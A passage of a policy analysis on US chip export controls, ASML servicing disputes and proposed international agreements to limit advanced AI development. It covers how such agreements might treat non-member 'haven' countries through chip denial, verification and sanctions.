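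The act seems to have kept this milder form. Eastland reports that negotiators replaced a ban on servicing restricted machines with a requirement to get US permission. On 4 December 2026, both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill. The Trump administration had given technical feedback on the act without endorsing it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

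### Stockpiles and local engineers

Chinese chipmakers bought more than $13 billion worth of DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). CXMT and YMTC reportedly hold enough of them for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would take years to hurt these two companies, so servicing is the more urgent question for the MATCH Act's supporters. The stockpile would also weaken a servicing ban, because each unused machine can supply a full set of spare parts.

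Labour may be easier to find than parts. ASML and Tokyo Electron hire most of their field engineers for China locally, and toolmakers often use subcontractors. If the toolmakers withdrew, these workers could do the same work for a Chinese employer at higher pay. Lithos Graphein, the pseudonym of a lithography veteran, told Hindustan Times that the machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese company that hopes to build its own. The company could hire ASML's local staff, take machines apart and collect their data.

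Local engineers could keep a machine running for as long as they had good parts. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might supply lasers, and unauthorised suppliers already sell copies of other components. Precision optics would probably be much harder to copy. ASML sends people from the Netherlands for some specialised repairs, and these could also become a problem, as engine overhauls did for Russian airlines.

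China's other option is to replace the machines. Analysts at the bank UBS expect it to make immersion machines in large numbers within two to five years, but not to have a workable alternative to EUV within a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*. If US licensing began in August 2027 and BIS refused every application, yields would start to fall between August 2028 and February 2029, assuming a lag of 12 to 18 months. Chinese replacements could be arriving at about that time on UBS's faster estimate, but on its slower one China would have to keep its ASML machines running for years.

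### ASML, The Hague and the bill's sponsors

In 2024, ASML's outgoing chief executive, Peter Wennink, said a ban on servicing chipmaking machines in China would not significantly affect the company's finances from 2025 to 2030 because it would cover only a few Chinese plants, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*. The MATCH Act is much broader than that ban. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full ban could cut revenue by 14–15% and operating income by 16–17%.

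Dassen's estimate equals €4.6 billion to €4.9 billion of ASML's 2025 revenue of €32.7 billion. That is several times the $1 billion to $1.5 billion usually cited as the service revenue at stake. He may have included sales of new machines, which few customers would buy without support. China's share of ASML's sales is already falling, from 29.1% in 2025 to an expected level of about 20% in 2026 (Zhang 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

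Dassen also argued that the restrictions would speed up Chinese competition. A plant that relies on ASML's engineers has good reason not to dismantle its machines, but loses that reason when the engineers leave. Representative John Moolenaar, one of the bill's sponsors, replied that China will "inevitably" use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market.

The record partly supports each of them. Chinese toolmakers increased their share of sales in China from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026 while ASML was still servicing its machines, so continued service does not prevent competition. But most of that growth followed the American restrictions of 2022, which gave Chinese plants a reason to buy from Chinese suppliers.

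Supporters of the act also say it would be fairer, because American toolmakers are barred from servicing China's advanced plants while ASML and Tokyo Electron earn money from doing so. American companies can reasonably complain about this, but it is only a reason to make the rules match, which the United States could also do by relaxing its own.

The Dutch government calls the act's reach beyond American territory "unacceptable". It wants to decide on licences itself, case by case, and the European Commission has joined it in asking Congress to drop the bill. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said "The US is not the boss of Veldhoven", referring to the town where ASML has its headquarters. The Dutch objection is strong for ASML machines with few American parts, but weaker for those with lasers from Cymer's factory in California, since the Netherlands would presumably also want a say in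 how others used Dutch parts.

Under decrees Beijing issued in 2026, a foreign company that breaks a contract because of another country's sanctions risks heavy penalties, according to IO+. If ASML had promised a Chinese plant five years of maintenance and BIS refused a licence in the second year, ASML would have to break either American or Chinese rules.

Refusing service would also hurt buyers of ordinary chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and consumer electronics. Hindustan Times warns that without new DUV machines China could not expand this production. Refusing to service existing machines would reduce current production. BIS could license servicing at the plants that make ordinary chips and refuse it at SMIC's advanced plants, but it would then need a way to check that nobody moved serviced machines or their parts to the advanced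 plants.

### Chips that nobody may service

BIS has also tried to deny service to the chips these plants make. Its guidance of 13 May 2025 applied General Prohibition 10 to three named Huawei Ascend models. Reed Smith explains that the guidance may also cover any other chip above a certain performance level from a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country. A company that already has such chips in stock may need to disclose them and ask BIS for authorisation.

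China's commerce ministry responded within days that anyone who carried out the American measure, or helped carry it out, could be breaking China's law against foreign sanctions. A Korean cooling contractor with customers in both countries could therefore be penalized by the United States for servicing a building full of Ascend servers and by China for refusing to.

Suppose the operator of the 10,000 H100s loses his American supplies and replaces the chips with Huawei's Ascends. He would no longer need Nvidia, because Huawei could provide signed firmware and spare boards and has little left to lose by ignoring BIS. His bank, insurer and contractors would still have to worry about General Prohibition 10.

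His tenants would also be at risk if they knew what they were renting, because the prohibition covers use too. The university may have American research partners and the hospital group may have American suppliers, so both have reasons to leave. The Chinese developer has fewer reasons to leave and might end up renting the whole building.

The operator would first have to obtain the chips. Huawei has to serve Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best products. At a yield of 40%, SMIC needs twice as many wafers per good chip as a plant with the usual 80%. If a servicing ban cut SMIC's output further, operators abroad would probably be among the first customers to go without.

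The guidance could lose its legal basis if China replaced the foreign machines and software altogether. A chip that Huawei designed and SMIC made without American technology would generally fall outside the EAR, so BIS would have no export violation on which to base General Prohibition 10. The United States could still threaten the operator's bank and contractors with secondary sanctions, which do not depend on American parts.

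## Proposed AI agreements and the countries that stay outside them

If China learns to make AI chips without American technology, the United States will find it much harder to act on its own to cut off a foreign data centre. Several groups of researchers, worried mainly about catastrophic accidents and misuse, have proposed agreements under which many countries would limit dangerous AI development. A country that refused to join could still rent computing to developers whose own governments had barred them from using it. The most detailed draft would deny such a country new chips and allow sanctions against it, with force as a last resort.

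### The limits in the 2025 draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation, sets out a draft agreement to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people until researchers know how to do so safely. The United States and China would lead the coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it did not exist when they wrote.

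Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and would need approval for those above 10²². They would also put every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have a TPP of 253,184, so the November 2026 US rule starts at about 47 times that level. At the efficiency the researchers assume, 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ operations. The operator's 10,000 H100s would need about 28 hours, and the Chinese developer's 6,000 about two days.

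The US rule depends on who the customer is, while the draft depends mostly on what the chips do. Under the draft, a Chinese company could run an existing model on 5,000 monitored chips, but an American company could not train a large new model anywhere.

### Chips and cloud services for non-members

| Supply | To a member | To a non-member |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval is the default, with tracking | Refusal is the default |
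| Machines for making AI chips | Needs the Executive Council's consensus | Refusal is the default |
| Other chips of the 28-nanometre generation or newer | No restriction | Needs authorisation |
| Rented computing in a member country | Available under monitoring | Available under monitoring, though members could ban it |

The draft is stricter about machines than about chips because chips last only a few years, whereas a country could join, use the machines to equip factories, and then leave.

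Article I also reserves for members the right to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. But a country that never signed has not accepted this restriction, and an operator there with 10,000 chips would keep them unless somebody seized or disabled them.

The article on chip sales does not cover repairs or firmware. A replacement board carries AI chips, so a member would normally refuse to supply it, but a cooling pump or a driver would fall outside the article. The United States could still withhold these under its own laws. Article I would bar other members from impeding "reasonable measures" against non-members, which might stop the EU from using its blocking statute to protect companies that serve a haven.

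Scher and colleagues would let non-members rent chips in member countries because the coalition could check how they were used. They mention banning such rentals, or the use of AI models over the internet, only as a possible later step. A hospital in a non-member country could therefore keep using AI even if its local data centre could not get new chips.

The training limits would also apply when customers in member countries rent chips from a haven, and each member would have to stop companies under its jurisdiction from exceeding them. If China joined, it would presumably have to stop the Chinese developer from renting the operator's 6,000 chips for a forbidden training run. The operator could then lose its largest customer because of an order from the customer's own government, which knows far more about the developer than BIS does.

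### Sanctions, sabotage and force

Article XII would allow members to take "Protective Actions" against anyone who was developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or was about to, even in a country that had not joined. Except in an emergency, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, a member could sabotage the project through a cyberattack, seize the chips or use military force. Any such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and would have to end once the threat had gone.

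The draft presumes that any unauthorised development above its limits aims at superintelligence. This gives governments a clear test, but a haven could fail it by letting one tenant train a model for little more than a day.

Members suspected of a violation would get a more gradual process, with 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain themselves. The Council could then require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. Only a member could start this process, even to complain about the misuse of force, so a non-member under attack would have to seek help elsewhere. The Council would review each Protective Action, but its decisions generally require consensus, so the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself.

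*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) relies on deterrence between rivals. It argues that a state making a bid for AI dominance should expect other states to sabotage its projects, and that this expectation can restrain it. A holdout need not sign anything for this deterrence to apply, but governments must correctly judge what a data centre is doing, which is difficult when it has many foreign tenants. Sabotage aimed at an AI developer could also shut down the computing of other tenants, such as a hospital group.

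Other researchers have largely left open how to respond to violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, leaves proportionate penalties to future work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the steps of escalation and ways to bring countries into agreements as unanswered questions.

### Eight proposals compared

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement and verification measures in eight proposals. Three include export controls on AI chips, and two include controls on the machines that make them. According to the paper, only the draft by Scher and colleagues restricts non-members' access to cloud computing, and that restriction is optional.

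This is partly because four of the eight proposals concentrate on verification, or checking that members keep their promises. One of them, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), argues that whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on how well states can verify it. Verification also matters for participation, since a government has little reason to give up large training runs if it cannot tell whether its rivals have done the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) explicitly leaves enforcement outside its scope.

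Verification also works differently for a non-member. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that governments could treat a member's refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear materials. A country that never agreed to admit inspectors would not be breaking a commitment by refusing them.

### Chips that nobody can find

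Koopmanschap and Barten use data from the research group Epoch AI, which counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them (78%) to their owners but located only about three million (15%). Of the 4.5 million without a traced owner, it attributes 1.12 million to China.

The 15% understates what a government could find, because Epoch AI looked only for large facilities and used public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could also trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That would still fill 100 data centres the size of the operator's.

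Large data centres are easier to detect than small ones. In one test, a program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same sort of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. A deliberately hidden facility might escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The 10,000-chip detection threshold comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies may do better.

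Most forms of denial require knowing who or where the target is. A bank has to know whose account to close, and Nvidia has to know which customer to refuse an update. A ban on sending chips to a whole country does not require this information, but the chips already there keep running. Most of a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would probably still work after three years without repairs.

Meanwhile, developers may need fewer chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls to a third each year. If that continued for three years, work that needs 10,000 chips today would need

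10,000 ÷ 3³ ≈ 370 chips.

With better training methods, the surviving H100s could do far more than the original 10,000 can now, so the draft restricts research into such methods. A non-member could ignore the restriction, though it would probably progress more slowly if most of the world's researchers had stopped publishing this work.

A commercial haven is easier to find than a secret government project because it has to attract customers and take their money. Investigators can follow the payments or pose as customers. Denial is therefore more likely to work against the operator in the example than against a government that hides a cluster for its own use.

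### What the review of 775 data centres suggests

Chip suppliers seem to have more leverage than data-centre operators. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* reports that every AI project outside the United States that disclosed its AI chips used American designs. American companies operated only 18% of the 775 projects it reviewed, but those projects accounted for 48% of total investment and 56% of investment in AI projects.

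The other 52% of investment includes projects with no identifiable operator, which account for 36% of the total. Some of these may turn out to have American operators. Only about 16% of the total definitely had a Chinese, domestic or other foreign operator. Chinese companies operated about 1% of the total outside China.

These figures suggest that the American position is strong but may be temporary. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, many projects did not disclose their chips, and the review warns that buyers may switch to other suppliers.

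A coalition would need the cooperation of some governments that have leverage over it. The review found more than $10 billion of projects without an identified American or Chinese operator in places such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory are South Korean. The coalition could hardly threaten to cut Taiwan and South Korea off from AI chips, because it would depend on them to make the chips.

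Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept the rules without formally joining, as it already accepts nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. A haven country could perhaps do the same, admitting inspectors in return for chips without joining a treaty that its voters or neighbours disliked.

### Whether pressure brings holdouts in

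Supporters of putting pressure on outside countries see access to chips as a reward for joining an AI agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which members would not export large quantities of the best chips to countries that had not met international safeguards. It treats the US chip controls of October 2022 as the start of such a system. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) suggests that states could also refuse to import AI from uncertified countries, much as they refuse flights from places without ICAO certification. That would shrink a haven's market, but it would be harder to enforce than a ban on flights because AI models are easier to smuggle than aircraft.

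The availability of Chinese alternatives is a strong objection to American pressure today but a much weaker one to the coalition in the draft. In China, local makers of chipmaking machines gained most of their market share after the American restrictions of 2022, and a holdout that expected to lose Nvidia's chips could buy Huawei's. Under the draft, however, China would be a member of the coalition, and Huawei could not normally supply a non-member either. The holdout would need its own chip factories, and Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a hidden one for frontier chips at present.

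The risk is therefore greatest before China joins, because an independent supply chain would later make it easier for China to leave an agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a state able to make chips could gradually abandon even an agreement enforced by controls inside the chips, by making new chips without them.

Pressure can also make staying outside more profitable. If most countries refused to host a forbidden training run, the remaining haven could charge more for it. At $10 per chip-hour instead of $2, the 6,000 chips would bring in about $526 million a year instead of $105 million. The coalition would then have to offer the host country more or threaten it with greater losses.

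The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 parties, has a mixed record. Scher and colleagues note that people generally credit it with limiting the number of nuclear states. But India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea left and continued its programme under UN sanctions.

To prevent a similar exit, the draft would require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues also mention offline licensing, controlled by several countries, that could stop a departing member's chips from working. These terms might discourage a haven from joining, since a country that never signed would not have promised to give up its chips.

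Better verification could make membership more attractive. Baker and colleagues argue that if governments could check how exported chips were used, they could replace some bans on whole countries and let suppliers sell more. A host country would have to admit inspectors or monitoring devices, but its hospitals and universities could get chips they might otherwise go without.

### One country's sanctions and a shared rule

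A coalition would probably want to use American sanctions, because the United States already has the staff and legal powers to impose them and can threaten to cut off a bank's dollar accounts. The draft would let a member act without waiting for a joint decision. This would help against a training run that could pass the limit in a day, although sanctions would rarely work that fast.

But the United States also uses sanctions and export controls for its own purposes. It lifted the order against ZTE after the US president called the punishment too harsh, and it exempted American companies from the November 2026 rule's licence requirement for chips sent to Malaysia. A Malaysian operator might reasonably doubt that the same officials would apply a shared rule evenly. Existing US rules would also fit the draft badly, because they single out Chinese customers and China would be one of the coalition's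 two leaders.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, as a safeguard for verification tools that can also enforce rules. A coalition could apply this safeguard to sanctions by having the US Treasury list a data centre only after the United States and China agreed that it had broken the limit. Either country could then protect a friendly haven by refusing to agree, but if both agreed, the operator would have little hope of replacing its American suppliers with Chinese ones.
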